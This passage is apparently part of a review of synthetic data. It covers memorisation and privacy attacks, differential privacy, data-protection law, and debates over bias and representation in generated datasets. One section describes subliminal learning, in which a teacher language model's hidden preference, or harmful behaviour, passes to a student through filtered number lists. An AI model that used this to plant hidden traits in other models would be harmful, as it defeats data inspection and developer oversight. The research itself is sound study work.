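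Rewriting also preserved meaning that a search for copied phrases would miss. By comparing the meaning of original and generated texts, Amin and colleagues could identify, with an AUC of 0.93, which *New York Times* comments the model had rewritten. Developers of language models also often produce training text by rephrasing. This may not matter much for public web pages, but rephrasing is a poor way to anonymise private messages.

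Medical images can leak more directly, because a generator may reproduce a patient's scan. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) cite a large evaluation by Dar and colleagues in which over 37% of patient records showed signs of memorisation and nearly 70% of generated samples were copies of patient data. They also cite earlier work that re-identified people from the anatomy in their brain scans with 100% accuracy. Such a scan can therefore identify a patient even without a name attached, and so can a generator's copy of it.

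Copying is not inevitable, but Scardace and colleagues list several things that make it more likely, including small datasets, duplicate images and long training. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026), diffusion models moved from reproducing their training images to making new ones when the training set reached around 5,000 images. Hospitals often turn to synthetic data because they have far fewer than that. The liver study that Jacobsen cites had 182 lesions, although it used a GAN and did not test for copying.

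### Differential privacy

The best answer to these attacks is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what is published. The definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's data. A procedure *A*, such as training a generator and publishing its output, is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

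P[*A(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*A(D′)* ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for the protection to fail.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record is in a hospital's dataset. The hospital publishes synthetic data with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Whatever it publishes can be at most e, or about 2.72, times as probable with Anna in the dataset as without her. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's belief can rise to at most

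(0.5 × 2.72) / (0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.73

The attacker may become more suspicious, but can't be sure. If the attacker had started with a belief of 1%, it could rise to at most about 2.7%. This limit holds for any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and the hospital can generate any number of records from the trained model without weakening the limit.

The choice of ε matters a lot, however. At ε = 10, the same calculation allows a belief of 50% to rise to 99.995%, so the guarantee is very weak. Real attacks may still reveal much less than the limit allows. When Amin and colleagues trained a text generator with ε = 10, they found no significant leakage in their own tests, although Meeus and colleagues' method detected a faint signal in one dataset, with an AUC of 0.56.

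The guarantee also depends on careful engineering. Stadler and colleagues tested two differentially private generators with ε = 0.1, which should have ensured a privacy gain of at least 0.89. For two of the five unusual patients, the gain was below 0.1. The software had read the range of each column directly from the private data, so a patient with an extremely high bill changed the range, which revealed their presence in the data. Fixing this mostly restored the protection. Similarity checks can undo it, because they compute their scores from the original records. Ganev and De Cristofaro list Hazy and Synthesized as offering differential privacy alongside such checks or filters.

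There is also a cost in accuracy. Stadler and colleagues trained models to predict how likely Texas patients were to die, using five categories of risk:

| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 records | Accuracy with 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, no formal guarantee | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With more records, the extra cost of differential privacy almost disappeared in this test, though at a value of ε that guarantees little.

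Differential privacy distorts counts of small groups proportionally more than counts of large ones. A standard way to publish a count privately is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, however large the group is. At ε = 0.1, the count is off by 10 people on average, which is an error of 1% for a group of 1,000 but 50% for a group of 20. A generator relies on many such counts and has to divide its privacy budget between them, which makes the noise larger still. Differential privacy therefore can't resolve the conflict over rare cases, because it hides the unusual patient by limiting what anyone can learn from that patient alone.

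### What anonymity leaves out

Some privacy objections would remain even if no attack ever worked. In *Generating reality and silencing debate*, Helm, Lipp and Pujadas argue that synthetic data can separate information from individuals but not from the groups they belong to. They imagine how a firm like Idemia might make training data for criminal investigations. Someone uses statistics to script a stereotypical crime scene, actors perform it, and a GAN generates more images from the footage. No real suspect appears in the images. But if the script associates crime with a certain neighbourhood or style of dress, a system trained on these images may learn to treat everyone who fits the description as suspicious.

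Differential privacy doesn't address this and isn't meant to. It lets researchers learn about populations while hiding who took part, so what they learn about a group can still be used against its members.

Helm and colleagues also argue that synthetic data silence debate. If only "real" data call for ethical scrutiny, a company can avoid questions about surveillance by saying that its data are artificial. They offer no evidence that debate has declined, and the growing number of privacy audits suggests that it hasn't among researchers. It may have declined inside companies, though. Some of the developers who spoke to Kapania and colleagues valued generated data because they could avoid lengthy procedures for securing rights.

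Susser and Seeman (2024), in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data*, argue that people expect consent and security for "real" data but may assume that "synthetic" data need neither. Susser and Seeman understand privacy as protection against inappropriate flows of information and the harms these cause, such as manipulation and social sorting. On this view, a face recognition system that helps police anticipate protests, or software that helps managers predict when workers will organise, threatens privacy even if it was trained only on synthetic data.

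The system would threaten privacy just as much if the developers had trained it on photographs of volunteers, so the objection is mainly to the system itself. Synthetic data add to the problem if they make such a system cheaper to build or easier to defend. Susser and Seeman accept that synthetic data can reduce some risks, and want each case judged separately. They also worry about democratic control. People whose data a company needs have some power to refuse or set conditions, and they lose that power if the company no longer needs their data.

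Steinhoff treats synthetic data as a way around resistance to surveillance. Synthetic data also appeal to companies, Steinhoff thinks, because taking people out of data production lets companies automate another step in building automated systems.

How far companies can avoid collecting real people's data depends on the kind of synthetic data they use. Microsoft's rendered faces come close, since artists and programmers can keep producing them without photographing the public. Idemia's GAN still needs a database of real people, and a bank still needs real transactions if its imitations are to keep up with new kinds of fraud. Synthetic data let these companies collect less, or get more out of what they have already collected. A product made with less surveillance can also increase surveillance when it is used.

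### How the law treats synthetic data

European and British data protection law has no general exemption for synthetic data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart apply to information about an identified or identifiable person, taking into account the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify that person. Whether they cover synthetic data therefore depends on the dataset. Susser and Seeman cite a scale from the UK's Office for National Statistics, which runs from files that keep only the original's structure, such as the types of variable, to replicas that preserve complex relationships between variables. A structure-only file is unlikely to identify anyone, but a generated scan that copies a patient's brain might.

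An EU advisory body of data protection authorities proposed three tests for anonymous data: whether someone can single out an individual, link records about the same person, or infer further information about them. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that a process vulnerable to their reconstruction attack fails at least the first two tests, and so does not count as anonymous under the GDPR. This is the view of two computer scientists, not a court ruling, but it shows why passing a similarity check is a weak basis for a legal claim of anonymity. Even if the output is anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis for training a generator on patients' records, because the training uses personal data.

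As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they cannot do this effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". Providers are therefore supposed to consider synthetic data first, and if it fails to reveal a bias, that can help justify using real people's records.

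## Generated diversity: the argument about bias and representation

Datagen was an Israeli company that sold synthetic images of people for training computer-vision systems. It offered datasets with "any variance you need" in age, gender, race, body mass and skin texture, and called its data unbiased. Jacobsen uses the company to show how generated diversity comes to look like a cure for bias, since developers can order whatever faces are missing from their data.

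Generating more diverse data only fixes bias if the bias comes from the data. Jacobsen argues that companies treat harm as a "training dataset problem", and sums up their reasoning as "Fix the data, fix the algorithm". He thinks critics should examine datasets, but not only datasets. He cites the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2021 that a model's design can produce bias just as easily as its data can.

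Suppose 95% of the training images show people from group A and 5% show people from group B, and the developer trains the model to make its average error as small as possible. Lowering group A's error rate by one percentage point lowers the average by 0.95 points, while doing the same for group B lowers it by only 0.05. Training will therefore favour a change that lowers group A's error rate by one point even if it raises group B's by 18. The developer could prevent this without adding images by giving both groups equal weight. Adding generated images of group B until the numbers were equal would also work, if they were as informative as real photographs. Generated diversity can therefore help, but balancing the data deals with only one source of bias.

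Jacobsen concludes that promising inclusion through generated data dismisses the claims of marginalised communities, makes protected characteristics redundant, and reduces the ethics of AI to entries in a training dataset. Protected characteristics are attributes, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. The claim that they become redundant is doubtful if taken literally. People can still complain that a system trained on balanced data treats them worse, and a developer who wants balance has to keep track of race and sex. The claim is more convincing as one about politics, because a balanced dataset can make it look as though the developer has already dealt with race.

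### What adding data does

For a later article, *The Logic of the Synthetic Supplement in Algorithmic Societies* (2024), Jacobsen interviewed makers of synthetic data in June and July 2022. They were staff at companies in the United States, Austria and Israel and medical researchers in Britain. An epidemiologist described software that detects when a dataset has too few patients from an ethnic group. If there are too few Chinese patients, for example, the software samples from the real ones and generates more, to "boost those underrepresented groups and balance out the real data".

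Jacobsen interprets this through the philosopher Jacques Derrida's argument that a supplement always alters what it is added to. Adding synthetic patients to a medical dataset can be a literal example. Suppose 1% of the patients in a hospital's records have a disease, and a developer generates sick patients until they make up half the dataset. This raises the odds of disease in the data from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99. A model trained on the new dataset will overstate each patient's odds by the same factor, even if every generated patient is perfectly realistic. A patient whose true risk is 10%, or odds of 1:9, will get odds of 11:1, a risk of about 92%.

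A developer who knows the original rate can correct for this, so the alteration alone doesn't prove Jacobsen's conclusion that the gaps in machine learning can never be completely filled. A British medical researcher he interviewed gave a better reason, "We can't create knowledge from nothing", which also applies to generated rare cases.

Jacobsen's other example is *Myriads (Tulips)*, a 2018 project by the artist Anna Ridler. She photographed thousands of tulips in the Netherlands and trained a GAN on a set balanced by colour, with 20% red, 20% white and so on. But 80% of the images it produced were red. Ridler noticed that the GAN favoured saturated colours but could not fully explain why.

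Her training data were real photographs, so the project did not test the effect of adding synthetic data. It better supports Hooker's point, because the imbalance seems to have arisen in the model or its training. It is also a warning to anyone who uses a GAN to make balanced data. A developer who noticed too many red tulips could discard some, but an imbalance in something nobody thought to count would be harder to catch.

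### Race as a setting

Datagen's customers built synthetic people from a catalogue of attributes. In *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference*, Jacobsen (2025) lists the catalogue's seven options for ethnicity: African, East African, Hispanic, Mediterranean, North European, Southeast Asian and South Asian. It had separate options for African and East African people, but none for Chinese, Japanese or Korean people. Even by its own standards, the catalogue did not offer every variation a customer might need.

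Jacobsen argues that synthetic data multiply differences, whereas critics have often accused AI developers of erasing them, for example by hiding race and gender from a model. But synthetic data include differences only as attributes that a developer can separate, adjust and recombine, as ConfigNet did with beards and children's faces. In Jacobsen's view, this makes race a setting, cut off from the history and inequality that make it matter. In a 2022 white paper, Datagen advised customers to "reflect the task, not the world" by spreading variation evenly through their data, such as variation in ethnicity, age, gender, lighting and type of smartphone camera. Jacobsen thinks a list like this removes the political difference between ethnicity and camera type.

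Separating attributes can, however, help engineers find the cause of an error. Photographs of different people differ in many ways at once, so it can be hard to tell whether a system failed because of skin tone, lighting or pose. With synthetic faces, an engineer can change one of these and keep the others fixed. Jacobsen quotes researchers who built a face generator partly for this kind of analysis. Such tests cannot show how a mistaken match affects someone's life.

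### Missing people and impossible people

Synthesis AI sold tools similar to those of Datagen, which closed in 2024. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) describe how one of them used Synthesis AI's software to evaluate face recognition. Vendors of face recognition often claim accuracy of 97% or more, but they tend to measure it under ideal conditions. The evaluation therefore used photographs of celebrities, made progressively worse to imitate surveillance footage. It measured how often a system could still pick the right person from a digital line-up of similar faces assembled for each celebrity.

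The evaluation also needed kinds of faces missing from the available photographs, which the software was supposed to generate with race set at random. The first dataset had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but most of the people were white. The software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. Whitney and Norman give no counts, and this was an early trial of one product, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

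They also criticise Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 rendered faces based on 511 scans. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women. Changing the hair, clothes and expressions can turn a few scans into thousands of faces, but it doesn't add people whose features weren't scanned. Whitney and Norman use the term "diversity-washing" for using synthetic data in a way that appears to answer a valid criticism of a dataset but addresses it only superficially.

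The Synthesis AI dataset was balanced by gender but lacked Black women, so a dataset can have the right share of each attribute and still have the wrong combinations. Suppose a third of the people in a census are women and 40% are husbands. A generator that matched both figures but assigned the two attributes independently would make about 13% of its people female husbands. Real generators learn how attributes are connected, but imperfectly.

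Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, looked for these errors in synthetic versions of 1990 US census data. The original had people from 40 countries, while one of the first synthetic versions had only 31. In another version, made with a GAN, the number of female husbands rose from 1 to 259, and 333 people were listed as both single and a husband or wife. Widowed women working in tech support, who were in the original, disappeared.

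Lee and colleagues call the wrong combinations "intersectional hallucinations" and consider them unavoidable, because data identical to the original would not be synthetic. But synthetic records can differ from real ones without including single husbands, and a simple rule could exclude that combination. It is harder to write a rule for how many widowed women should work in tech support. Checking every combination is also impractical, since ten attributes with five values each have 1,125 two-way combinations and 15,000 three-way ones.

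They accept that careful curation can preserve rare cases if the people making the data know what to look for. The dataset reproduced the combination of age, income and gender fairly accurately, so it might suit one study but be misleading in another.

### Do errors fall for the people who need it?

Jacobsen himself cites evidence that a flawed dataset can still improve a model. Akrout and colleagues (2023) found that adding synthetic images to the training data of a skin-disease classifier raised its accuracy and helped it with unfamiliar images. McDuff and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) reported that training on darker skin types made a model more robust, perhaps because the task was harder.

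However, overall accuracy can rise while the gap between groups widens. Suppose 90% of patients have light skin and 10% have dark skin. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% for the first group and falls from 70% to 68% for the second, overall accuracy rises from 88% to 91.4%, but the gap widens from 20 to 26 percentage points. The liver study that Jacobsen cited in 2023 does not show whether the gap between patient groups narrowed, because it compared types of lesion rather than groups of patients.

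A good test would measure errors separately for each group, on real images, with and without the synthetic examples. It would also compare synthetic examples with simpler methods, such as rotating existing images or giving a group more weight. Synthetic images seem most likely to narrow a gap between groups when the missing variation is well understood, as with lighting on different skin tones. They are a riskier substitute for real images when a disease looks different on dark skin and few photographs show how.

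Sellers of synthetic data often report other numbers. Ravn (2024), in *The overlooked politics of synthetic data performance metrics*, describes a report in which Gretel AI scored the similarity between synthetic and real data from 0 to 100. Other researchers have tried to score the fairness of datasets. Ravn argues that such scores influence what people do as well as measure it, just as universities change to suit rankings. A high score may encourage people to use a dataset without asking what it is for.

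Ravn's argument develops Jacobsen's third conclusion, that ethics is reduced to what a dataset contains, but Ravn doesn't show that any company has behaved this way. The concern applies mainly to scores for the dataset itself, and less to error rates for each group, which measure how a system treats people.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Later research on subliminal learning provides a more direct test of whether bias can be treated as a problem of data alone. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the phenomenon in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the usual procedure:

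1. Instruct a language model, called the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and the punctuation between them.
3. Train another model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student can become more likely to choose cats, even though its training data contained no mention of them. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, which used wolves instead, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

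Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a geometric explanation for the case where training instils the teacher's preference. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and learning the preference moves the teacher a distance ε in direction *u*, where *u* has length 1. If the student then takes a small training step *d*, the square of its distance from the teacher changes by

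‖*d*‖² − 2ε (*d* · *u*)

If the step points even partly in direction *u*, the second term is positive. For a small enough step, the second term outweighs the first, so the student moves closer to the teacher and may pick up the preference. This reasoning does not apply to a student with different starting parameters.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some, but it was much weaker. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on ordinary ones:

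| Teacher and student | Share of students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

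Nief and colleagues regard the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In the wolf test, the share also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed an opening instruction that the student had seen during training. Tang and colleagues got transfer without LoRA, so LoRA is not necessary for the effect. But most of their detailed tests used small models, and their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

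The effect also occurs in models that process images. Hatami and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer pandas, then had it count shapes and write numbers. A student trained on those numbers chose the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a control. For facial features such as beards and hats, the gains were only 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most were too uncertain to rule out chance.

These findings support Jacobsen's objection to separating data from algorithms. The same list of numbers can change one model a lot and another hardly at all, so a developer cannot judge a dataset's effect just by reading it. But a developer might detect some of these signals with better statistics. Tang and colleagues made random lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models.

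The experiments tested something very different from racial bias in face recognition. Most looked at preferences for things like animals, trees and colours, although Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful behaviour. Rendered faces are a different case because a graphics program has no learned preferences to pass on, though its designers' choices can still introduce bias.

### Who benefits from inclusion

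If a skin-disease classifier misses fewer cancers in people with dark skin, those patients are better off, whatever the sellers of synthetic data claim. Jacobsen accepts that criticism of poor representation is "valuable and necessary", but thinks it is not enough. He already argues in the 2023 article that inclusion can leave a harmful use unchanged. He quotes Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who describes inclusion as "an ethics of social change that does not upset the social order", and cites Sara Ahmed's point that people who are included have to accept the terms of their inclusion.

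This reply is weak in the case of the skin-disease classifier, because patients generally want an accurate diagnosis. It matters more for police face recognition. Whitney and Norman note that mistaken matches have led to wrongful imprisonment, so fewer mistakes would protect innocent people. But the police might also use a more accurate system more often. If the rate of false matches halved while the number of searches tripled, there would be 50% more false matches. Whitney and Norman don't measure whether accuracy has this effect, and neither does Jacobsen. Police could also use a perfectly accurate system against protesters, which is the danger Susser and Seeman described.

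Generated diversity can also weaken people's power to object. The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies, including the photo service Everalbum, to delete models they trained on deceptively collected data. Whitney and Norman argue that synthetic data can make such cases harder to bring, because it may be unclear whose data a company used or whether anyone withheld consent.

In 2019, after researchers had criticised racial gaps in face recognition, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a more balanced collection of real people's photographs. It then faced a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law for using people's images without written consent. Synthetic faces might have spared those people from having their photographs used, but might also have left them with no grounds to sue. This gives some support to Jacobsen's argument that generated inclusion can write off people's claims. Whitney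 and Norman still see a place for synthetic data that developers create responsibly or generate from photographs people agreed to share.

Marianna Capasso takes a more constructive approach in *Synthetic Data as Meaningful Data. On Responsibility in Data Ecosystems* (2025). She argues that people should judge synthetic data by more than their resemblance to real data. Anyone who asks whether the data are good should also ask "For whom? In what context? At what cost?" She wants synthetic data to support "algorithmic reparation", which means actively addressing historical and systemic bias. She also wants developers to keep adapting their systems as society's values and needs change.

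A hospital could apply this by asking patients with dark skin which diagnostic mistakes harm them most, generating images to address those mistakes, and rechecking error rates as its mix of patients changes. Asking the same questions about police face recognition might show that the people missing from the dataset do not want the system at all, and adding synthetic faces would not address that objection.
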